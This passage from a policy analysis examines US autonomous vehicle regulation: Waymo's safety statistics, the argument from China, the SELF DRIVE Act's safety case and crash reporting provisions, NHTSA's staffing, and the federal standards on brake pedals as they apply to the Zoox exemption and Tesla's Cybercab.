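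### Why so many miles reveal so little about deaths

Cruz's case was mainly about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. In February, Peña told the committee that Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (Potter, 2026) reports NHTSA's estimate of 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 200 million miles of ordinary driving would result in about two deaths.

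Two expected deaths are too few to show whether a company is safer than the average driver. If deaths happen independently and the expected number is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). A company exactly as dangerous as the average driver would therefore have about a 13% chance of driving 200 million miles without a death. By the end of June, with 271.3 million miles, the expected number had risen to 2.8 and that chance had fallen to 6%. A company would need about 294 million miles without a death to get below the usual 5% threshold, or about 465 million with one death.

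This calculation is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo's comparison does not apply, and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo would have passed 294 million miles by about September, so a crude test may soon be possible. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test fatalities and does not report them separately.

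It counts deaths together with serious injuries instead of separately. Its percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, against 58 for average drivers over the same distance. That is good indirect evidence that Waymo also has fewer deaths, unless its few serious crashes are unusually deadly. The exact ratio is less reliable because it depends on so few crashes. Peña said in February that Waymo had ten times fewer such crashes than human drivers, and Waymo said 20 times fewer in September. One more crash would lower Waymo's figure to about 14.

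Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, putting its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the collision, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulation is, but they bear directly on deaths.

### Smith's reply: other countries did it without AVs

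Smith agrees that American roads are far too dangerous. He told the committee that about 100 Americans die on them every day, and that he would advise communities to be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving". But he disagrees about why the deaths continue. He said that driving in the United States is twice as dangerous per mile as in Canada or Australia, and that over 15 years in which American road deaths rose, other wealthy countries cut theirs without "a vast secret fleet of automated vehicles".

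Federal data support his account of the United States. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), deaths rose from 32,744 in 2014 to 43,230 in 2021, then fell to an estimated 36,640 in 2025. The death rate per 100 million miles was 1.08 in 2014 and 1.10 in 2025. AVs cannot explain the recent fall, because all the miles in Waymo's record come to less than a ten-thousandth of the about 3.3 trillion miles Americans drove in 2025.

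The differences between states are also large. In the first quarter of 2026, Massachusetts had 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles and Mississippi had 1.60. Smith said that, as a South Carolinian, he is ten times more likely to die in a crash than his friends in the United Kingdom. That comparison overstates the gap between the two countries, because South Carolina's roads are deadlier than the US average and a risk per person also reflects how much people drive.

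If Smith's figure for Canada is right, matching Canada's death rate would save about 18,000 American lives a year at 2025 mileage. That is a strong reason to pursue other road safety measures but a weaker reason to go slowly on AVs, because a country can do both, as Waymo points out. Better roads and lower speeds would also make robotaxi passengers safer. Smith's comparison does weaken the suggestion that Congress must choose between a federal AV law and the current death toll.

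### Whether national rules would save lives sooner

The argument that safer vehicles call for a federal statute received the least support at the hearing. In its notice, the committee says that the patchwork of state laws has slowed AV adoption, but this is hard to show because Waymo has expanded under those laws.

The number of lives AVs could save also depends on how much they drive. If they cut deaths by 80%, which nobody has yet shown, they would have to replace about 114 billion miles of human driving a year to save 1,000 lives annually at the 2025 death rate. That is 3.4% of the national total and more than 600 times Waymo's pace in early 2026. A year's delay at the industry's current size would lead to very few additional deaths, but a delay that held back growth for a decade could lead to thousands. The argument therefore depends on how much faster AVs would spread under national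 rules, which nobody at the hearing estimated.

The number of lives saved also depends on whose driving AVs replace. Farrah cites a study by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, which found that replacing 1.3% of California's drivers with AVs could have prevented 411 deaths between 2020 and 2022, and replacing 13% could have prevented 1,342. Ten times as many AVs would save only about three times as many lives, which makes sense only if the most dangerous drivers switch first. A robotaxi that carries a drunk person home from a bar probably does much more good than one that replaces a careful professional driver. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, adds a little risk.

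Public opinion may hold AVs back at least as much as state law does. Farrah reports a J.D. Power survey in which 77% of people who had ridden in an AV were comfortable with AV testing on public roads, compared with 35% of non-riders in the same cities and 21% of people nationally. He takes this as a sign that exposure builds trust. Some of the gap must come from nervous people staying out of robotaxis. But if he is partly right, a badly run company could set back the careful ones.

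Waymo also argues against waiting by citing modeling from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying AVs only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than holding out for much safer ones. This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but someone must still establish that a given company's vehicles are safer than human drivers at all, and the public evidence for that comes mostly from Waymo.

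### The argument from China

The second argument runs:

1. Chinese AV fleets are growing quickly, at home and abroad.
2. The country whose companies lead will set standards for the rest of the world.
3. A federal statute would help American companies lead.

Farrah gave the most evidence of growth in China's AV industry. Baidu, a technology company, operates about 1,700 AVs. Pony.ai, a robotaxi company, provides more than 26,000 trips a week in China, and its rival WeRide has licenses in five countries. More than 50 Chinese cities are testing AVs. By August 2024 the government had issued 16,000 test licenses and opened 32,000 kilometers of road for testing. A 2020 national strategy called for at least a fifth of new vehicles sold in 2030 to be capable of Level 4 driving.

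These numbers show serious competition, though some of them reflect plans more than current service. A car with a test license may still have a human driver, and sales may fall short of a target. The witnesses still put the United States ahead. Farrah called it the global leader, and Peña said Waymo had the world's largest fleet and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, about 15 times Pony.ai's figure. Farrah gave no trip count for Baidu, which has the larger Chinese fleet in his figures.

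The competition is mainly in countries other than the United States and China. Chinese companies plan to expand in Singapore, Dubai and Abu Dhabi, and are considering Germany and the United Kingdom. Waymo has announced plans for London, Munich and Singapore, so it would compete with them in Singapore and possibly in Germany and the United Kingdom.

Peña warned that without a national framework in the United States, Chinese companies would "fill the gap" and set safety and technical standards for everyone else, but he did not explain how. WeRide's licenses came from five countries, which suggests that host governments make their own decisions. They might well borrow good American rules, such as a tested requirement for a safety case, if the United States had them. That is a reason for Congress to have NHTSA write strong standards, but not to override the states before those standards exist.

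Smith objected to the last premise, saying in his written answers to senators that he did not understand why others at the hearing had connected preemption with China, since Congress can preempt some state law but not the law of another country. Taken alone, this objection is a little unfair to the companies. They claimed that easier growth at home would bring them the money and experience to compete abroad, which does not require Congress to change anything in China.

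Smith also wrote, more damagingly, that current Chinese law requires a company to negotiate with each city where it wants to run AVs without a safety driver. The Chinese fleets that worry Cruz and the companies therefore grew up under a patchwork of rules more local than the American one. Farrah could respond that Chinese cities are often eager partners because policy support runs from the national government down to the city. If so, the advantage comes from official support, which a preemption clause would not provide. Farrah does not want the United States to copy Chinese policy. Smith credits the industry's present strength to basic research that the federal government paid for decades ago.

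### Keeping Chinese vehicles out of the United States

Congress can also respond to China by restricting Chinese technology at home, which doesn't require a national AV framework. The Commerce Department had already done some of this through its connected vehicle rule, issued near the end of the Biden administration, which restricts vehicles, software and hardware linked to China or Russia on national security grounds. Connected vehicles exchange data with outside networks, as nearly all new cars do. Peña told the committee that Waymo supported the rule, which would ban Chinese AV software in the United States starting in 2026. Waymo therefore had little reason to fear a Chinese robotaxi company in Phoenix, whatever Congress did about state law.

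On 22 July 2026 the same Senate committee approved the Connected Vehicle Security Act (S. 4429), which would write these restrictions into statute and widen them. The bill came from Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. According to Li (2026), *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, it would add Iran and North Korea to the countries covered and could bar vehicles from any manufacturer more than 15% owned or controlled by Chinese entities. Moreno presented the bill as a matter of security and industrial survival, warning that a hostile government could remotely take over a car's steering and brakes.

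Cruz supported the bill but thought it too broad. In prepared remarks reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances 7 Bills, 6 Nominations* (2026), he called the security risks real but warned against "an indiscriminate measure". One of his objections, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026), was that the definition of hardware would push carmakers toward General Motors batteries costing about $5,000 more per vehicle, when restricting the batteries' wireless communications would be enough. Duckworth offered an amendment to bring the definition back in line with the Commerce Department's existing rule. It failed 9 to 19, even though Cruz and Cantwell both backed it.

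Cruz also objected to the 15% ownership test, which could apply to Mercedes-Benz. Chinese investors hold nearly 20% of the German company, which has plants in Alabama and South Carolina. Cruz proposed replacing the fixed limit with the broader set of factors the government uses to review foreign investments, then withdrew the amendment. Moreno replied that the provision would not take effect until 2030 and allowed for waivers. The committee approved the bill by voice vote with the ownership test still in it, and Cruz warned that it would not pass the full Senate in that form.

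## A safety case and a national crash database as the federal baseline

Most of the public evidence on AV safety comes from Waymo, but a federal law would cover every developer. To address this, the industry proposes that each company write a safety case before it deploys its vehicles and report crashes to a national database afterward. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require both. How much these requirements would protect the public depends mostly on who reads the safety case and what companies may leave out of the database.

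### How a safety case works

A safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Peña, aerospace, nuclear power, rail, defense, and oil and gas already rely on them. Building one takes four steps:

1. The company makes a claim, for example that its robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk on the streets of one city, at any hour, in rain but not in snow.
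2. It sets out an argument, which breaks the claim into smaller claims that together would make it true. One might be that the car notices pedestrians at night, and another that it stops safely if a sensor fails.
3. It supports each smaller claim with evidence, such as simulations, track tests and records of real driving.
4. Someone reviews the whole case for missing hazards, weak evidence and steps that don't follow.

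Suppose a robotaxi reaches an intersection where the traffic signals are dead. The company claims that its cars get through such intersections safely and without blocking them. It argues that the car recognizes a dark signal, treats the intersection as an all-way stop, and asks a remote assistant for guidance when unsure. Its evidence is many simulated intersections and some logs from cars that encountered a broken signal.

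Even if all of that were true, the case could still be bad, because it assumes that signals fail one at a time. Say the company has 20 remote assistants, who need a minute for each request, and a power cut makes 200 cars send requests within two minutes. The assistants need ten minutes to answer them all, so the last car waits in the road for about eight. A good reviewer would ask about this before it happened.

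Waymo's remote staff were overwhelmed in a similar way in San Francisco in December 2025. Smith writes that the company had planned for individual traffic signal failures but had not considered somewhat wider ones. A year earlier, a federal advisory committee, with Smith as vice-chair, had warned about dead signals and slow communications.

### How it differs from a test or an approval

Regulators have other ways to check a vehicle, and a safety case can replace them or go alongside them.

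| Method | What it examines | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Performance test | Whether the vehicle can do a fixed task, such as stopping in time for a dummy | The tester, using a published pass mark |
| Type approval | Whether a design meets the rules before it goes on sale | A public authority |
| Self-certification | Whether the vehicle meets the FMVSS | The manufacturer, with possible checks by NHTSA later |
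| Safety case | Whether the company has good reasons to believe the system is safe | Depends on the law that requires it |

A performance test applies the same standard to every company, but it covers only the situations its designers thought of, and a developer can tune its software to pass. A safety case can cover rare events like a citywide power cut, but the company chooses what to prove and what counts as good enough.

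A law that requires a safety case must also specify who judges it. California requires a safety case and then decides whether to grant a permit, which is fairly close to type approval. The House bill would combine the safety case with self-certification.

### What the industry proposed and what the House bill would require

Farrah asked Congress to have NHTSA require a safety case with six parts:

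- a technical description of the ADS and how it fits into the vehicle
- an explanation of how it performs every element of driving
- the engineering methods behind its design and assessment
- a description of its safety performance
- evidence that it has the necessary driving competencies
- an explanation of how it detects and responds to crashes

The competencies are things the system must be able to do. Farrah listed five:

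- do all the driving within its ODD, and recognize and respond to the limits of that domain
- detect and respond to other road users, including pedestrians and emergency crews
- hand control back to a human when necessary (Level 3 only)
- bring the vehicle to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, when necessary (Levels 4 and 5)
- obey traffic law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced by Robert Latta of Ohio, follows this outline closely. It adds a cybersecurity plan, a description of any lights or digital messages a stopped vehicle uses to warn others, and a specific reference to school buses. Neither list mentions remote assistance, so a company could cover every item without addressing the queue in the example above.

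The manufacturer would write the safety case for each version of its ADS and choose the criteria for judging the system's performance. NHTSA could write rules on what a case must contain. It would have until 30 September 2027 to turn the requirement into a federal safety standard, and would have to explain to Congress if it missed the deadline. Smith points out that "manufacturer" is unclear when one company builds the car and another builds the driving system. On a narrow reading, some AVs might reach the road without anyone being required to write a safety case.

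**Who sees it.** NHTSA does, if it asks. The bill gives the public and state regulators no right to read a safety case.

The bill would not require NHTSA to approve the safety case. A company could begin selling vehicles once it had developed its case, without sending it to anyone. The law firm Sidley reads the bill the same way in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

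A company that had no safety case, or refused to hand it over, could face civil penalties. But the bill has no procedure for rejecting a safety case that covers every required item but is unconvincing. NHTSA could argue in court that such a case falls short of the statute, which requires evidence that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk". More likely, it would open a defect investigation under its existing powers after something had gone wrong on the road.

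The drafting is also careless in places. The bill twice refers to competencies in "paragraph (5)", but they are in paragraph (4). Paragraph (5) requires a report to Congress within four years on whether automated driving needs its own new safety standards. The numbering is easy to correct, but the four-year deadline matters more because it suggests that the bill's sponsors expected the safety case to be used without common performance standards for some time.

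### What Waymo does already

Waymo's process goes well beyond what the bill would require. Peña told the committee that the company uses 12 methods to judge whether its system is ready for a given hardware and software configuration, ODD and number of miles. Some are traditional engineering methods, such as risk management, and Waymo developed others for automated driving. They draw on simulation, closed-course tests and driving on real roads. Waymo then uses the safety case to test the assumptions behind the methods and the credibility of the evidence.

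Approval has three layers. The head of each method compares the results with Waymo's acceptance criteria and writes a report. A steering committee of senior leaders combines the 12 reports into a recommendation. The board makes the final decision. Its three executives are the chief product officer, one of the two chief executives, and Peña.

Everyone in those three layers works for Waymo, so the outside audit matters. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, found that Waymo's safety case program follows an industry group's best practices and the international standard ISO 15026. That is good evidence that Waymo builds and manages its case properly, but weaker evidence that the case is complete. A company can follow a standard on how to argue for safety and still overlook a hazard, as Waymo did with the dead signals. The bill would not require a less careful competitor to have an audit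 or an approval board.

### Smith's alternative: judge the company

Smith doubts that anyone can establish an AV's safety in advance by examining the vehicle. Direct proof takes millions of miles on real roads, which a new system does not have. Regulators therefore need a proxy, and Smith thinks the best one available is the company's trustworthiness. A trustworthy company explains how it approaches safety, gives the public good reason to accept the explanation, and is candid about its failures. Smith cites two companies that he considers to have been, at best, sloppy with safety data.

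Soon after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company showed regulators and some journalists a video of a human driver hitting her first, but did not show or mention the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

In 2019, a driver relying on Tesla's driver-assistance system went through a stop sign, killed one person and seriously injured another. For years Tesla insisted it did not have key data about the crash. An independent expert then recovered the data from a module in the car, and Tesla acknowledged it had a copy on its servers. A jury's verdict against the company included $200 million in punitive damages, and a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

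These cases are strong evidence that regulators should be able to get crash data without relying on the company's account of it. They give less support for using a company's trustworthiness as a proxy for safety. Regulators could use that proxy before deployment only if they could measure it then, and what these cases revealed about Cruise and Tesla came out only after people had been hurt. Two examples chosen in hindsight also cannot show that less trustworthy companies crash more. In addition, the Tesla system was driver assistance, so the SELF DRIVE Act's safety case would not apply to it.

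In a letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for mandatory safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. These might make a company's trustworthiness easier to inspect, because an inspector can check whether the company has such procedures and follows them. The House bill does not require safety management systems.

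Smith also told the committee that safety is "a marriage, not a wedding". Vehicles stay on the road for decades, sometimes longer than the companies that made them, so outsiders must question a safety case and the company must keep updating it. The bill partly meets this demand by requiring a case for each version of an ADS. But it doesn't define a version, and it doesn't clearly require a new case when the roads change or the sensors wear out but the software stays the same. *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), by House Energy and Commerce Committee staff, describes a duty to "establish and maintain" a safety case, but the bill requires a company only to develop or complete one.

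### The demand for outside checks

Two consumer groups wanted someone other than the developer to judge an AV's safety. In a letter to the committee on the day of the hearing, Consumer Reports (2026) said it was not enough for developers to "grade their own homework". It asked for independent verification of safety claims and incident reports, and for enforceable standards even if the framework centers on a safety case. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, about two-thirds wanted stricter safety standards for AVs than for ordinary cars, and 79% supported a "vision test" for AVs.

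The other group, the Center for Auto Safety, testified in the House in January on a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act. *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce* (Brooks, 2026) compares the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers write and grade themselves and "never have to turn in". NHTSA could demand the document, so "never" is too strong. But a company would not have to tell NHTSA or the public before deploying, and the agency might not know there was a case to ask for. Brooks, the group's director, wants mandatory performance standards and independent review. Both would cover Level 2 systems, which Brooks says have caused far more deaths and injuries than all higher levels combined.

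The industry could reply that prior approval would be slow, and that a regulator with little experience of AVs might approve the wrong things. As a middle course, Congress could require companies to file their safety cases with NHTSA before deployment and pay for an independent audit, as Waymo did voluntarily, without making them wait for approval. Waymo would find it awkward to object, since it calls such audits fundamental to its safety strategy.

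### What the national database would collect

NHTSA already collects crash reports under Standing General Order 2021-01. According to NHTSA, the order applies to manufacturers and operators and covers Level 2 driver assistance as well as ADS. An early version required companies to report crashes that met its main criteria within five days, and to report every other ADS crash involving injury or property damage by the month after it happened (NHTSA, 2021). The agency streamlined the order in April 2025. In March 2026 it proposed to keep collecting the reports, with modifications (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

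Because this is an agency order, a future administrator could revoke it. A database written into law would be harder to abolish. But the bill now before the U.S. House would replace the order for vehicles with an ADS, and it would require less data in several ways.

A company would have to report a crash if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds beforehand and the crash involved:

- a death
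- an injury that sent someone to a hospital
- an airbag deployment
- a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- a tow

Farrah had asked for "a meaningful minimum damage threshold" without naming an amount. The bill sets no dollar figure, but its list has much the same effect. A robotaxi that dented a parked car and drove on would not appear in the database. One reason to leave out scrapes is that human drivers rarely report theirs, so the two can't be compared. But small crashes are common enough to reveal a problem early, whereas Waymo has had only about three crashes with a serious injury or death in more than 271 million miles.

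The reporting deadline would also be looser, at 30 days after the crash or 10 days after the company learns of it, whichever is later. A company that learned of a fatal crash the same day could wait a month to report it while the rest of its fleet ran the same software.

The bill's most useful addition is a requirement that each manufacturer report every quarter how far its vehicles travel with the ADS engaged. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for companies that don't publish them. But the bill requires only a total, not miles by city or type of road, and human crash rates vary a great deal between places. The mileage reports would also stop after five years, just when there might be enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

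State agencies could see the crash reports but would have to keep confidential anything that federal rules treat as business information. The public would see the rest. This is close to what Farrah wanted. Consumer Reports would protect only true trade secrets, and Brooks complains that companies already redact their reports to NHTSA without good reason.

A bigger gap is that the database would contain only crashes and miles. It would omit incidents without a crash, such as a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine, or 200 robotaxis getting stuck at dead traffic signals. Consumer Reports asked for near misses, hard braking, evasive steering and system disengagements to be included as well. Brooks preferred another House proposal, the AV Safety Data Act, which would write NHTSA's existing order into law and extend it to such incidents. Collecting more reports would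 not necessarily make them more accurate. NHTSA has found that companies sometimes labeled a Level 2 system as an ADS, or the reverse, and has had to work with them on corrections.

### Whether NHTSA could do the work

Cantwell (2026) said in *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement* that NHTSA had lost 25% of its employees in the Trump administration's cuts, that its Office of Automation had only four people at one point in 2025, and that the agency opened 41% fewer recall investigations that year than in 2024. She did not cite a source for these figures. The office may have been down to four people only briefly, and the fall in investigations could have causes besides staffing. But Smith also called the cuts to the automation team "devastating", and told Cantwell that the whole office could fit in a McDonald's.

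If ten companies each released a new version of their software every month, they would produce 120 safety cases a year. Four employees would each have to review 30, or one about every eight working days, with no time for anything else. The bill would not require NHTSA to read any of them, so a small agency could run the system, but it would also be less likely to know which safety cases to request.

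Cantwell was skeptical of safety cases for a related reason. After watching Boeing's troubles, she warned against relying on "a checklist" without strong oversight, and doubted that either Boeing or NHTSA understood software as well as it should. Airliners already need federal approval, so her example suggests that approval does little good if the officials don't understand the engineering.

The industry agrees that NHTSA needs help. Farrah's association supports more money for the agency, and Moravy urged Congress to equip it for the new technology, as The Washington Times reported. But Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026) notes that the SELF DRIVE Act authorizes no new funding. A companion bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, would authorize NHTSA's main safety programs for five years.

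The deadlines are also optimistic. The SELF DRIVE Act set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for the final rule on the database, less than eight months after Latta introduced the bill, and NHTSA has been slow to finish rules on automated vehicles.

### NHTSA's 2026 move toward rules on road behavior

In July 2026 NHTSA began work on a common measure of how well an AV drives, which the safety case lacks. Its plans for the year, published on 7 July, included a rulemaking on "ADS Performance Assessments", according to the law firm Venable's newsletter, *The On-Ramp* (2026). In the entry, as quoted by Sidley, NHTSA anticipates "ultimately identifying ADS behavioral competencies" that companies would have to assess. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants tests objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term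 ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

NHTSA listed the plan as an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, the earliest formal stage, in which an agency asks for comments and imposes no requirements. It would still have to propose a rule, take comments on that and issue a final version. Its 2020 request for comments on much the same subject had produced no rule by March 2026. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that on 26 June the agency also withdrew its proposed AV STEP program, which covered the safety and transparency of vehicles with an ADS. Still, the agency is acting under powers it already has, so federal driving standards could exist without Congress passing a framework.

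Such standards would meet part of what Consumer Reports and Brooks asked for, since every company would face the same tests. They would work best for skills that can be tested in staged situations. A test could easily show whether one robotaxi treats a dead traffic signal as an all-way stop, but it would be much less likely to show what happens when 200 robotaxis request help at once. To assess that, NHTSA would need a safety case and staff with time to review it.

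## Vehicles without steering wheels or pedals

Some Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards require particular controls, such as a brake pedal, as well as a level of performance, so an AV without those controls could be illegal to sell however well it drives. NHTSA can rewrite the standards or exempt a company from them, and Congress can declare that they do not apply to AVs. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained an exemption in summer 2026. Tesla put its Cybercab on the road without an exemption, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same day.

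### The brake pedal rule

FMVSS 135 has covered the brakes of cars and light trucks since 1995. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the standard sets stopping distances but also requires a foot pedal for the ordinary brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. A robotaxi whose software works the brakes by an electronic signal would violate the standard if it had no pedal, even if it stopped in a shorter distance than any rival. Its maker could add a pedal to comply, but a passenger might press it by accident and override the software in traffic.

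According to Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, NHTSA confirmed that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal.

In *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019), NHTSA asked how it could test vehicles without manual controls against its crash avoidance standards. Its 2022 rule on protecting occupants defined "manually operated driving controls", and NHTSA now uses that definition to separate cars that a person can drive from cars that nobody can. TTNews reports that General Motors stopped work on its Origin AV in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty about the missing controls.

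### Amending the standard

On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed to require a brake pedal and parking brake control only in vehicles with manual driving controls. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* stresses that stopping distances would stay the same. In a car without a brake pedal, on-board equipment would have to work the brakes, so a company could not rely on commands from outside the vehicle. The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat.

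The test would also change slightly. In an ordinary car, testers measure stopping distance from when someone presses the brake pedal. In a car without one, Crowell explains, they would measure it from when the system sends the electronic command to brake.

In principle, this is probably the best of the three solutions because it removes equipment that nobody needs and keeps the performance that protects people. It also applies to every company, with no limit on the number of vehicles. But the amended standard would test only the brakes. If a robotaxi traveling at 30 miles per hour detects a child one second late, it travels 44 feet before its software commands the brakes, and the test would not count that distance. NHTSA acknowledges that its proposal does not address whether a car brakes when it should. The agency also has not yet taken a position on how a passenger should be able to tell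 the car to stop.

The process is also slow. NHTSA extended the 27 July comment deadline by 30 days. In September it said it was working on eight rulemakings of this kind and looked forward to finishing them "in the coming months". It said the existing standards would remain in force until then.

### Granting an exemption

Under NHTSA's main exemption process, called Part 555, a manufacturer can apply to temporarily sell vehicles that do not meet particular standards. NHTSA publishes the application, takes comments, and then publishes its decision and reasons. One ground for approval is that the standards would prevent the company from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, which is a large part of the appeal. MEMA (2026), the vehicle suppliers' association, argued that controlled exemptions let companies validate new technology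 in real use.

The disadvantage for companies is the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Zoox eventually plans to build 10,000 robotaxis a year at its California factory. At that rate, the company would use up a year's allowance in three months.

A House proposal would raise the cap to 90,000 vehicles a year, halfway between the limits in the failed House and Senate bills of 2017. Exemption reform is part of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), the companion to the SELF DRIVE Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup* (2026) describes the changes only as "significant reforms". Under the higher cap, a company with a two-year exemption could deploy 180,000 vehicles before seeking a renewal. A good argument for raising the cap in steps, as the 2017 bills would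 have done, is that a company can fix or withdraw 2,500 faulty vehicles much more easily than 90,000.

### Zoox's exemption

Zoox first tried to proceed without an exemption. In July 2022 it said it had certified that its robotaxi, which has four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals, met every federal standard. NHTSA investigated and in December 2024 reported several apparent failures to comply, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025). In a letter to the agency, Zoox suggested that the standards were ambiguous about manual controls and that NHTSA could resolve the ambiguity by interpreting them. But Zoox understood NHTSA's position to be that an exemption was required.

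An exemption in August 2025 covered the vehicles Zoox was already running as a demonstration. A commercial exemption followed on 31 July 2026, less than five months after NHTSA (2026) published the application. It lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year until 31 July 2028 and exempts them from parts of eight standards on brakes, wipers, defrosters, lamps, rear visibility, glass, interior impacts and crash protection.

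Besides meeting conditions on brakes and wipers, Zoox must report extra data, use remote operators based in the United States and publish a map of where its vehicles run, according to CarScoops (2026), which cites Reuters. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it may expand as Zoox's technology matures (NHTSA, 2026). These authorizations are similar to California's staged permits but apply only to Zoox.

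In granting the exemption, NHTSA did not find that Zoox's software drives as well as a person. NHTSA wrote in its decision that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from a driving system when it decides on an exemption. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) takes this to mean that NHTSA must look narrowly at the vehicle, for example at whether it stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal.

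Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there is no evidence yet that AVs are safe. That general claim is hard to reconcile with Waymo's injury record, but the record isn't evidence about Zoox. TTD, a federation of transport unions, had asked NHTSA to reject the application for lack of verifiable information on risks such as outsiders interfering with the controls.

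NHTSA may not keep this kind of oversight for long. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says companies may no longer need exemptions once the agency updates the standards. NHTSA would then have no exemptions to attach conditions to.

### Tesla's Cybercab

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, two-seat cars with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting every applicable standard, a step Zoox had tried in 2022. NHTSA opened an investigation with *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000. The agency wants to examine the process and data behind the certification, and to find out how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the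 Cybercab.

A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that $139 million is at stake. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), one request concerns the FMVSS 135 clause "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". In another, NHTSA asks whether Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car. If it did, removing them afterward might violate a separate ban on disabling required safety equipment.

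Tesla says the car complies but has not publicly explained why. It asked for eight more weeks to reply, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. The public version of its answer is one sentence designating the entire file as confidential business information. The investigation was still open in early November.

Tesla could argue that a rule about foot controls makes no sense in a car without a driver, or, like Zoox, that the standards are ambiguous. NHTSA's June proposal weakens both arguments, because the agency would have little need to lift the pedal requirement for cars without manual controls if the requirement did not already apply to them.

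An exemption would not suit Tesla's plans. The company opened invite-only orders for the Cybercab in November at $29,990, with deliveries due in December (Malik, 2026, *MKBHD Orders a Tesla Cybercab to Decide Head-Shaving Bet*). At that price, Tesla presumably has to sell far more than the 2,500 cars a year that an exemption allows.

Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Tesla and the Trump administration both want to remove the barriers to vehicles without steering wheels or pedals, and may disagree only about the timing. That timing also matters to other companies. If NHTSA lets the Cybercab stay on the road under the old standards, Zoox will have accepted a cap and a list of conditions for nothing, and the next company will have little reason to apply for an exemption.

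Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the agency can force Tesla to recall its robotaxis. A recall over a missing pedal would be much harder to carry out than most of the industry's recent ones, because a software update cannot add a pedal.

### Having Congress declare the rule inapplicable

The SELF DRIVE Act would let manufacturers leave steering wheels, brake pedals and other manual controls out of Level 4 and 5 vehicles. The permission would cover every company at once, with no cap, and a future administration could not reverse it alone. The bill would not entirely replace the June proposal, because NHTSA would still have to work out how to test the brakes of a car without a pedal.

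The bill also addresses two narrower rules that the industry wanted changed. The first is the "make inoperative" ban, which forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling equipment installed to meet a federal standard. It mainly affects cars that either a person or an ADS can drive. If the owner of such a car falls asleep while the ADS is driving and a foot slips onto the brake pedal, the manufacturer would want the software to ignore the pedal. But the pedal is required equipment, so disconnecting it might be illegal. The bill would let manufacturers disable certain controls, which seems sensible as long as the controls work again before anyone has to drive.

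The second is the testing exception, which Congress created in 2015. It frees manufacturers that were already selling certified vehicles from the FMVSS during road tests, on condition that they do not sell the test vehicles afterward. There is no obvious safety reason to exclude newcomers like Zoox. The House bill would authorize "limited testing and evaluation" for commercial purposes, which is close to the industry's request to carry paying passengers and freight during tests. A company could exploit this by running an ordinary taxi business and calling it a test to avoid the conditions that come with an exemption.

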